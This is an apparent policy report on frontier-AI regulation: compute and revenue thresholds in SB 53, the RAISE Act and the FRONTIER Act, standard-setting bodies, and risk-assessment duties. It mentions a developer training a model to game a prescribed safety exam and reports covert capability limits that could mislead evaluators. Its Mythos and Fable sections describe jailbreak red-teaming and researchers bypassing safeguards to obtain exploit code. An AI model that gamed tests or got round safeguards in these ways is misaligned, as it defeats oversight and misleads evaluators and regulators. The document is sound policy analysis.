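A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and has no lower threshold for specialized models. The main difference from the vetoed bill is that developers' duties are lighter. The Future of Privacy Forum lists, among the provisions dropped, a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. A badly placed threshold does much less harm if crossing it requires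 developers to publish documents rather than build a shutdown mechanism.

### California and New York

Under SB 53, any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must meet basic duties, such as publishing a transparency report when it releases a model. If the company and its affiliates also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a *large* frontier developer and must also publish a safety framework.

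New York's legislature first based the RAISE Act's coverage on cost. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a version with thresholds of about $100 million in training costs, and $5 million for smaller models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model. By including distilled models, the bill closed a gap that California had left open. After negotiations with the governor, New York replaced the spending test for developers with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. This simplified compliance for companies operating in both states, but it also excluded companies that spend heavily and earn little.

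Any threshold can tempt developers to stay just below it, and Brookings, a think tank, notes the worry that SB 53's thresholds create this kind of "regulatory cliff." The revenue threshold seems unlikely to have much of this effect, because few companies would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework, and counting affiliates' revenue makes it hard to get under the threshold by splitting a business in two. Staying under a compute threshold could become more attractive as better methods reduce how much capability a developer gives up by doing so.

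Because California's threshold may become outdated, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill started from California's approach. The June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan defined large developers by revenue alone, with a threshold of $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan's office published, added AI development spending as a criterion and introduced a third tier. The sponsors aimed to spare smaller firms, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight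 of Advanced AI* (2026).

| Tier | Test, counting affiliates and the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million of revenue *and* at least $1 billion of AI spending | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
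| Very large | Also over $5 billion of revenue *and* at least $10 billion of AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization |

A developer must meet both a spending and a revenue threshold to enter the middle tier. A company that had spent $3 billion on AI in three years, three times the spending threshold, and trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would stay in the lowest tier if it had no revenue. It would not have to write a safety framework, hire an auditor or register, and it would owe no transparency report until it deployed a model. Yet the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes an emergency power to halt development or internal use at *any* frontier developer. The government could stop this company's model, but it would have no routine way to learn about the model unless the company reported an incident.

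Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is such a company, or close to one. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, but it has not disclosed whether it has trained a model above the compute line. Such a company would soon be covered once it started selling, since $50 million over three years is only about $1.4 million a month. Replacing "and" with "or" would close the gap completely, but it would also cover large businesses that do little AI research.

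Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of her revision on 19 November, with the full text to follow. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the revision adds a new category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor without human help. This makes the gap more awkward, because a laboratory that sells nothing and uses its models only to build better ones is the clearest example of that risk but would have the fewest obligations under the July tiers.

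A second weakness of the bill's July text is that officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The new under secretary in the Commerce Department would have to set them to cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in efficiency. But those gains make smaller training runs more dangerous, and covering those runs would require lower thresholds. The European Commission can adjust its threshold in either direction.

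Three invented companies show how the choice of test changes who is covered. The first is the company with no sales. The second is a retailer with $20 billion in yearly revenue that spends $200 million a year on AI and has trained a model of the same size. The third is an AI company with $2 billion in yearly revenue that spent $4 billion on AI over three years and whose largest model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The last column applies a Michigan bill described by the Reason Foundation. Under that bill, a developer is covered if its spending over the past year reached $100 million and a single model cost it at least $5 million, regardless of compute.

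| Company | EU AI Act, if it offers the model there | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, July text | Michigan bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales, 1.2 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk duties | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Retailer, 1.2 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk duties | Large developer | Lowest tier | Covered |
| AI company, 3.6 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

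### Regulating the company and not the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose basing regulation on the company. They distinguish what brings a developer under the law (the trigger) from what the law then regulates (the target), which people often conflate. The trigger would be a characteristic of the company, such as spending around $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and the target would be the company's conduct as a whole.

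They argue partly that compute thresholds are flawed, especially now that much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning and from computation during use. They also argue that many of the risks are not specific to one model. Weak security exposes every model a company has, and careless management affects them all. Staff may also use an unreleased model to write the code for the next one. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers as whole institutions, as well as regulating their products. A high spending threshold would exempt start-ups, whatever they trained.

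Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would miss a small company that used a very efficient method or a good distilled copy to build something dangerous for far less than $1 billion. A compute threshold might miss it too. A carmaker that spent over $1 billion a year on self-driving software could also fall under rules meant for general-purpose models, unless coverage also depended on the kind of AI being developed. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the list of advisers in *Trust but Verify* by Singer and colleagues.

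Legislators have combined the two approaches. A model triggers SB 53, but the law partly regulates the company, since a safety framework has to cover internal governance and security. The FRONTIER Act goes further, with tiers based on spending that set how much a developer must do. Compute still determines which developers are covered, so the third company in the table is not covered however much it spends.

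### Firms that modify someone else's model

SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text both add the compute from the original training run to that of any fine-tuning a developer applies to a preceding model. Under a literal reading, a small software company has a frontier model if it downloads one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises firms to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute.

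California's definition of a frontier developer supports a narrower reading, because it refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and this company has used only 10^22 operations. The federal definition lacks those words, so it is more open to dispute. Other drafters have set explicit thresholds. SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned model only if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. The European Commission's guidelines treat a firm as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is 4 × 10^25 operations in this example.

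Thresholds this high exempt ordinary customers, who could never comply with a frontier developer's duties. But the thresholds also exempt one of the most worrying modifications, training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, because it takes far less computation than either threshold.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

None of the American definitions exempts a model because its developer publishes the weights. The July FRONTIER text gives publishing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a developer that had offered a model only through its own interface would have to publish a new transparency report before releasing the weights. The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they have systemic risk. In each case, the original developer keeps its duties even though it no longer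 controls the copies.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so it matters in practice whether these laws reach foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act would apply to entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", the usual wording for the limits of Congress's power. That probably covers a Chinese company that sells access to American customers. It less clearly covers one that posts free weights on a website and does no other business with Americans. The AI Act applies to anyone, anywhere, who puts a model on the EU market, and generally requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

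It is easier to write a law that covers foreign developers than to enforce it against them. Officials need to know a model's training compute, which outsiders can only estimate if the developer does not publish the model's parameter and token counts. A fine also has little effect on a company with no staff, property or sales in the country. Authorities have more influence over intermediaries, such as cloud providers that host the model for local customers, but these definitions apply to whoever trained it. A capable foreign model can therefore be widely used in a country even if its developer has never contacted the regulator there.

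## How safety standards are written and updated

Anderljung and colleagues expected precautions that succeeded as company policy to become formal standards and perhaps law. They wanted safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives to help develop the standards, and suggested open calls for comment, which governments already use for privacy and cybersecurity standards.

Voluntary standards can have considerable legal weight. Since the 1980s, EU product laws have set broad goals and relied on technical standards for details such as what counts as "sufficiently robust". Members of the World Trade Organization have also committed to using international standards in their regulations as far as possible. The engineers who write a standard can therefore decide much of what a law means in practice.

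### From company practice to law

Safety frameworks have moved further than other standards from voluntary company practice to legal requirement. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Its safety levels are modelled on the biosafety levels that US health agencies set for laboratories, according to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). By the end of May 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks, and 16 companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. In September 2025, California made frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers.

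That process took two years, and no standards body had first written a standard for such documents. Companies still chose which tests to use and which results counted as dangerous.

| Effort | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tests and danger levels in developers' frameworks | Company practice |
| CAISI guidance on testing models | Draft best practice |
| EU Code of Practice | Shared practice with official approval; following it helps to show compliance with the AI Act |
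| ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Published voluntary standards for AI in general |
| CEN-CENELEC standards | Formal standards for high-risk uses of AI, long overdue |
| White House minimum internal controls | Due 31 January 2027; voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act minimum requirements (July text) and SAFE AI Act standards | Proposed legal requirements |

### Principles and rules

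With a rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, the legislator decides in advance what is acceptable and the police only have to measure. A principle, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the decision to the driver, and an official judges it afterwards. For a frontier developer, "keep risk at an acceptable level" is a principle and "test the model for dangerous capabilities before release" is a rule. The rule becomes more specific if it sets the test, the number of attempts and the score that counts as dangerous.

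Rules give companies certainty and are cheap to enforce, but they go out of date, and companies can follow them to the letter while defeating their purpose. Schuett and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests. A developer could do something similar by training its model to refuse the exact questions in a prescribed biology exam without removing the underlying knowledge. Principles are harder to evade this way and leave room for better methods, but checking compliance takes more work, and officials may treat similar companies differently.

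Most regimes mix the two, and Schuett and colleagues think the mix should vary by requirement. It also varies with the level of law. A statute might require safeguards against misuse, an agency's regulation might require evidence that those safeguards withstand determined attempts to bypass them, and a technical standard might set a score for resistance to jailbreaks. They would let the developer choose how to reach that score, because the best technique keeps changing. But they think a regulator can already write specific rules about what developers must report.

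### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2023 proposal, recommend that governments begin mostly with principles and add rules as good practice emerges. They state seven assumptions:

1. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are immature.
3. Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
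5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
7. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

They acknowledge that the fourth assumption supports either approach, since a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also look for loopholes in a rule. They therefore recommend combining principles with close oversight. Regulators would need the power to investigate and to correct bad practices, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its model is safe enough. A law that gives developers discretion without giving anyone the power to reject their choices follows only part of this advice.

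American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with specific requirements for power plants and moving towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the US military had developed the technology first, whereas AI regulators started out knowing less.

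That gap has narrowed since 2024, at least in cybersecurity, where the UK's AISI now builds tests that developers' best models struggled with until this autumn. Assumption 5 is therefore weaker for hacking than for risks such as loss of control, and specific rules for testing cyber capability could reasonably come first.

### California lets the developer write

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No official approves the framework beforehand, but the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it.

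In February 2026, a dispute arose over the wording of a safety framework that OpenAI had written and was free to rewrite. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated its cyber capability as "High", a level for which the framework prescribed extra safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law by releasing the model without the promised safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only if a model with high cyber capability could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

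This arrangement rewards vagueness, because a company that makes few specific commitments is less likely to violate them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A developer that used such a clause would still be following its framework. Singer and colleagues count the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

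### The EU lets experts draft and officials approve

The AI Act gave the European Commission's AI Office until 2 May 2025 to have a code of practice ready. Work began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society groups and elsewhere. Thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March and collected comments on each.

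The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission has warned that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information.

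Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying duties, so an accepted way of showing compliance is now more valuable to them. Under the Act, the Code is a stopgap until there are European standards for general-purpose models, and the AI Office is to encourage revisions to it as those standards emerge. The Commission could have imposed common rules if the drafting had failed, which gave companies a reason to help it succeed even if they disliked parts of the result.

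### Standards bodies and their delays

CEN and CENELEC are European organizations that write technical standards for products such as toys and electrical equipment. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them to write standards to accompany the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, such as skipping the final vote on any draft already approved at the public consultation stage, and aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

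Those standards cover high-risk uses such as hiring, not the duties of frontier developers, so standards for frontier models would largely have to be written from scratch. The law's duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them to as late as December 2027, partly because the standards weren't ready.

These bodies work slowly because national delegations look for consensus and the experts are mostly volunteers whose employers pay for their time. The Commission then has to check a finished European standard before it creates a "presumption of conformity", under which a company that follows the standard counts as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise.

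The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Auditors can certify a company against the standard, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The standard covers how an organization manages AI of any kind, so a certificate does not show whether a particular model can help someone make a weapon. ISO normally reviews a standard only every five years.

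In the United States, NIST took two years to produce its AI Risk Management Framework, even though it does not need votes from national delegations. Congress told it to write the framework in January 2021, and it published the framework in January 2023. NIST has moved less steadily on frontier models. It released a first draft of its guidance on managing misuse risk in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. CAISI, the NIST body that has handled this work since June 2025, published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in January 2026. Companies face no penalty for ignoring any of these documents.

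### An agency sets the minimum

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would keep the developer as author but have an official set a floor. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules:

- minimum requirements for safety frameworks
- the licensing and oversight of independent verification organizations
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is large enough to matter legally

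American agencies usually make such rules in a fixed order. The under secretary would publish a proposal, invite public comments, and issue a final rule with reasons and answers to the main objections. A company that thought the rule arbitrary could then ask a court to strike it down.

Finalizing the rules within 180 days would be hard. Under a 1993 presidential order, a White House office reviews significant rules, normally for up to 90 days before they are proposed and up to 90 more before they are final. These reviews alone could take all 180 days, leaving no time to draft the rules or read public comments.

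Experience with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is also discouraging. Congress gave the responsible agency three and a half years to finish the rules. In June 2026, four years after the law passed, the Institute for Security and Technology noted that there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

The deadline may not survive in any case, because Trahan's revised bill, as Hashim and colleagues note, has no binding federal safety standards.

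The White House has set itself a shorter deadline. Its minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, 124 days after the companies signed the Accord. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act on the day it was introduced, 23 July, the Act's minimum requirements would have been due by 19 January, only 12 days earlier.

The White House can move quickly because its standards will not be law. No statute requires it to publish a draft or answer comments, and it cannot fine a company that ignores the standards. But if Congress or an agency later copies them into binding rules, as the 2023 route would suggest, the choices made in those four months could last much longer than the Accord.

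### Comparing the four authors

| Author | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Industry's main influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (SB 53) | Weeks, with a review every year | Knows its own models best | The legislature required the document, but the public has no say in its content | Writes the text |
| Experts, then officials (EU Code) | Nine months | Independent specialists, with comments from companies | Open participation and official approval | Comments, meetings and the threat not to sign |
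| Standards body | Two years or more | Strong on engineering and management, thin on frontier models | Formal consensus, though many groups can't afford to take part | Pays many of the people who do the drafting |
| Agency (FRONTIER Act, July text) | 180 days on paper, possibly years | Has to hire it or borrow it | Powers from Congress, public comment and review by courts | Comments, lawsuits and the supply of test methods |

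The EU's method has the best record so far. People with no stake in the companies wrote a detailed text in nine months. Its weakness is that the drafters needed companies to sign. A code that every major developer rejected would have been of little use, so each company's threat not to sign was a reason to soften the text. An agency doesn't have this problem because its rules bind everyone, but it can lose months or years in court.

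Legitimacy also matters for practical reasons, because some precautions require a judgement about how much risk the public should bear for the sake of a useful model. An engineer can measure how often a safeguard fails, but that doesn't settle how many failures are acceptable. It would be sensible for specialists to choose the test methods and for elected or accountable officials to set the acceptable level of risk.

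### Industry influence

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, can happen without corruption. AI companies have most of the experts, the best models and the internal test results, and an official who relies on the companies for information may gradually adopt their view of what is reasonable.

The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that a neutral law based on benchmarks written by industry is "in effect, an industry regime", and found a clear example of this danger in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. Under that plan, CAISI would formally own the methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, but would create them together with developers and use measurements that the developers supplied. Developers would therefore help decide what counts as dangerous, since that depends largely on how the measure is designed.

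Companies also write draft laws. In October 2026 Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought the bill would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today, and saw it as a victory for the company's business interests over its safety concerns. Lobbying doesn't prove capture, though. Within two months members of Congress had proposed two bills stronger than the FRONTIER Act.

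Open processes can still give industry an advantage. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs of the EU Code, while other participants had much less chance to be heard. Corporate Europe Observatory also found that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the CEN-CENELEC committee on AI. The chairs had good reason to talk to the developers who would have to carry out the Code, but those developers had more chances than their critics to explain what they found impractical.

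Excluding companies would leave standards to be written by people who have never trained a frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore suggests controlling how industry takes part. The agency would publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and make the final decision on the text. The Institute also wants conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods for staff who move between companies and government, because a government evaluator can hardly avoid hiring from developers.

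The pool of specialists is small, and they move between AI companies, government and policy research. Among the people who wrote or advised on Singer and colleagues' report on SB 53, one is now at Anthropic, one is at OpenAI, and one works for the California office that receives the state's incident reports. Paying government experts well enough to keep them would probably help as much as any rule about such moves. The Institute estimated that the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thought that competing with industry salaries would strain this budget more than running tests would.

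### Keeping a standard up to date

The ossification objection is that a standard is written for current technology and then stays in force after the technology changes, because revising it is slow. The cyber ranges described earlier show how quickly a standard could become outdated. Suppose a statute passed early in 2026 had made The Last Ones the required test and treated any model that completed it as dangerous. No model had completed it at the time. By July, even an open-weight model well behind the frontier had done so, and the test no longer separated the most dangerous models from the rest. By December, models were also solving AISI's harder replacement.

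A law can avoid this problem by requiring developers to use a current test from a list that an agency maintains. The statute then states only the principle, and the agency can replace a test without going back to Congress. But a body that is free to update its requirements is also always open to lobbying. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that public notice, comments and a stated reason for each change give some protection when the requirements are binding. These steps also slow down updates, so an agency has to give up some flexibility to get that protection. It could use the full procedure to set the level of acceptable risk, which should change rarely, and a faster one to replace a test that is no longer useful.

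Events can also prompt an update. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add requirements for containing models to the FRONTIER Act after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The bill was still a draft, so an amendment was relatively easy to propose. Once a bill is law, changing it requires a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

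Even the new Congress could find it difficult to override a veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Anything that needs frequent revision is therefore better kept out of the statute.

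### Tests before duties

The Institute for Security and Technology found that many requirements in OpenAI's blueprint depend on tests that nobody has agreed on. Better procedure can't solve this problem, whoever writes the requirements. There is no accepted way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control of a model. The Institute considers the methods unsettled even for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities.

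GPT-6 Astra recently beat AISI's hardest range but solved none of Irregular's top-grade challenges. A law that set its danger level at "passes the hardest available test" would have classed the model as dangerous if AISI did the testing, but not if Irregular did. In biology, an eight-week laboratory trial like the one with novices would be too slow to run before every release, so a regulator would have to accept a quicker substitute and decide how far to trust it.

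Some duties can start before any of this is in place. Companies already publish frameworks and transparency reports, and the Institute considers disclosure the part of OpenAI's plan closest to ready. Reports can't be compared until there is a common test, and outside audits require a written standard and qualified auditors. Federal preemption should come last, because a law that displaced California's rules before the federal tests existed would leave developers subject to neither. The three bills now in Congress largely avoid this problem by leaving stronger state laws in place.

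Governments differ on whether standards or audits come first. Illinois makes large developers follow a framework from 2027 and begins compulsory audits in 2028, which gives auditors time to learn the work. The White House has reversed this order, and companies are supposed to hire their outside auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. Signing a contract early does little harm, but the auditors will start without knowing what the government considers adequate.

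The 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues criticize, looks more reasonable if CAISI uses the time to build and try out tests. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost from the start. A single date for most of the other measures is harder to defend. Cyber tests could support a legal duty much sooner than tests for recursive self-improvement could, so Congress could bring each duty into force when its test is ready. But the risks nobody can yet measure would then go longest without specific rules, and a regulator would have to rely on a general principle and its own judgement in the meantime.

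## What the standards require of a developer

A paper by Anderljung and colleagues proposed four standards that cover a model from training to everyday use. The developer assesses the model's risks, lets outsiders check the assessment, bases the release decision on it, and keeps monitoring the model after release. Specialists mostly accepted these ideas at the time. In a survey that the paper cites, 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release, and the same share supported outside audits and close monitoring of models in use. It is harder to settle what counts as an adequate test and what a developer must do when the result is bad.

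### Assessing the risk

A risk assessment covers a model's dangerous capabilities and its controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its users and developer intend. The developer starts testing during training, on copies of the model saved along the way, because a dangerous capability may appear well before training ends.

AI models can become easier to control even as the risk from their misbehaviour grows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document of test results, describes the model as the company's best-aligned so far by essentially all available measures. Yet Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as higher than for its earlier models, though still very low. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

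The result also depends on the baseline. Anderljung and colleagues would call a capability dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk compared with what people could do without it. To assess how much a model helps with biological weapons, Anthropic compares it with the tools available in 2023. If it used its rivals' current models as the baseline instead, it could often report that its own model added little, and so could each rival. A fixed baseline avoids this, but a model may then count as dangerous even if people can already get the same help elsewhere.

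California's SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how the company defines and tests for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer then summarizes the results in a transparency report for each new model. The EU Code is more specific, requiring its signatories to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They send the findings to the AI Office in a model report.

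### Letting outsiders check

A company that wants to launch a product is not the best judge of whether it is safe to launch. The 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues therefore called for outside auditors and for red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Both need skill in drawing out a new model's abilities, access close to a real user's, and enough time and money. Their results must also be published or sent to a regulator. The proposal warned that a shallow check can create false assurance.

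The time for evaluating a model is easy to cut short. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be weaker if CAISI had too few staff to finish evaluations on time.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to report how far they were involved with each model, but it does not require outside testing. The EU Code requires independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

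### Four categories of risk

The third standard ties release to the assessment. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four categories, with an invented example of each.

| Assessed risk | Example | Release rule |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | No extra restrictions from frontier rules |
| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person but has no new insights | Release with careful monitoring, and keep the weights from high-risk parties; perhaps move to the first category after about 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk |
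| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release only with the best available safeguards, such as identity checks, limits on fine-tuning, banned uses and strict monitoring; test the safeguards too |
| Severe risk that the developer cannot reduce with enough confidence | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of a COVID-level pandemic and order its manufacture | No release; protect the model from theft, consider deleting it, and experiment further only with great caution and independent experts |

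Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code adopts these categories, and both let the developer propose how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively internally. Under the Code, developers define their own measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, and they must record their reasons.

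### Watching a model after release

The 2023 proposal suggested repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months, and before any large update, because a model's abilities can grow after release. If the model had moved to a different category, the developer would promptly change its safeguards. The developer would also need the legal and technical means to withdraw the model at short notice, so it could not publish the weights until doing so appeared safe enough.

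California requires a new transparency report when a developer substantially modifies a model. The EU Code requires an updated model report when the developer has reason to think its earlier conclusions no longer hold, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models.

### Holding back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write code to exploit them, without human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to organizations that maintain important software and restricted its use to cybersecurity work.

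That fits the third category well. But a general release that April would have fallen into the fourth, because Anthropic did not think it had strong enough safeguards. The categories therefore work only if a developer applies them to a model and its method of release together.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to hold the model back, according to a footnote in the system card. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behaviour, and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic restricted the model largely because of the model's hacking ability, which it assessed separately. A less cautious company could have released the model to everyone without breaking the same policy.

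The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some partners had access well before 7 April and that this should have counted as a public deployment. A framework that doesn't define "release" lets the developer decide when this duty begins.

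### Releasing Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after that announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company had moved on from its view that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The capability had not gone down, since Fable, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a restricted version that is comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

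The difference was in the safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by distillation. They pass these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic for 30 days to catch attacks spread over many requests. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

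The judgment was harder for biology. In its system card for the two models, Anthropic judged that they did not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Fable therefore passes most biology and chemistry requests, including those from legitimate researchers, to the weaker model.

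Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research and dropped the policy after researchers and developers objected. Hidden limits also undermine outside testing, because an evaluator who measured Fable's skill at AI research without knowing about the limit could have underestimated what the underlying model could do.

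Fable soon needed a reassessment. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern.

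The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Fable returned on 1 July.

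The episode shows how much the assessed danger of a jailbreak depends on the models used as a baseline. Under the 2023 proposal's test, a jailbreak that reveals only what weaker public models can already do adds little danger, but it may still be a sign that someone could bypass the same safeguards to get something worse.

### How large the jump was

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, so outside estimates matter. AISI tested Mythos Preview and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called it "a step up" over earlier models. But Tom Quinn noted on the news site DIGIT that the tests could not show whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

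Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits a flaw once somebody has described it.

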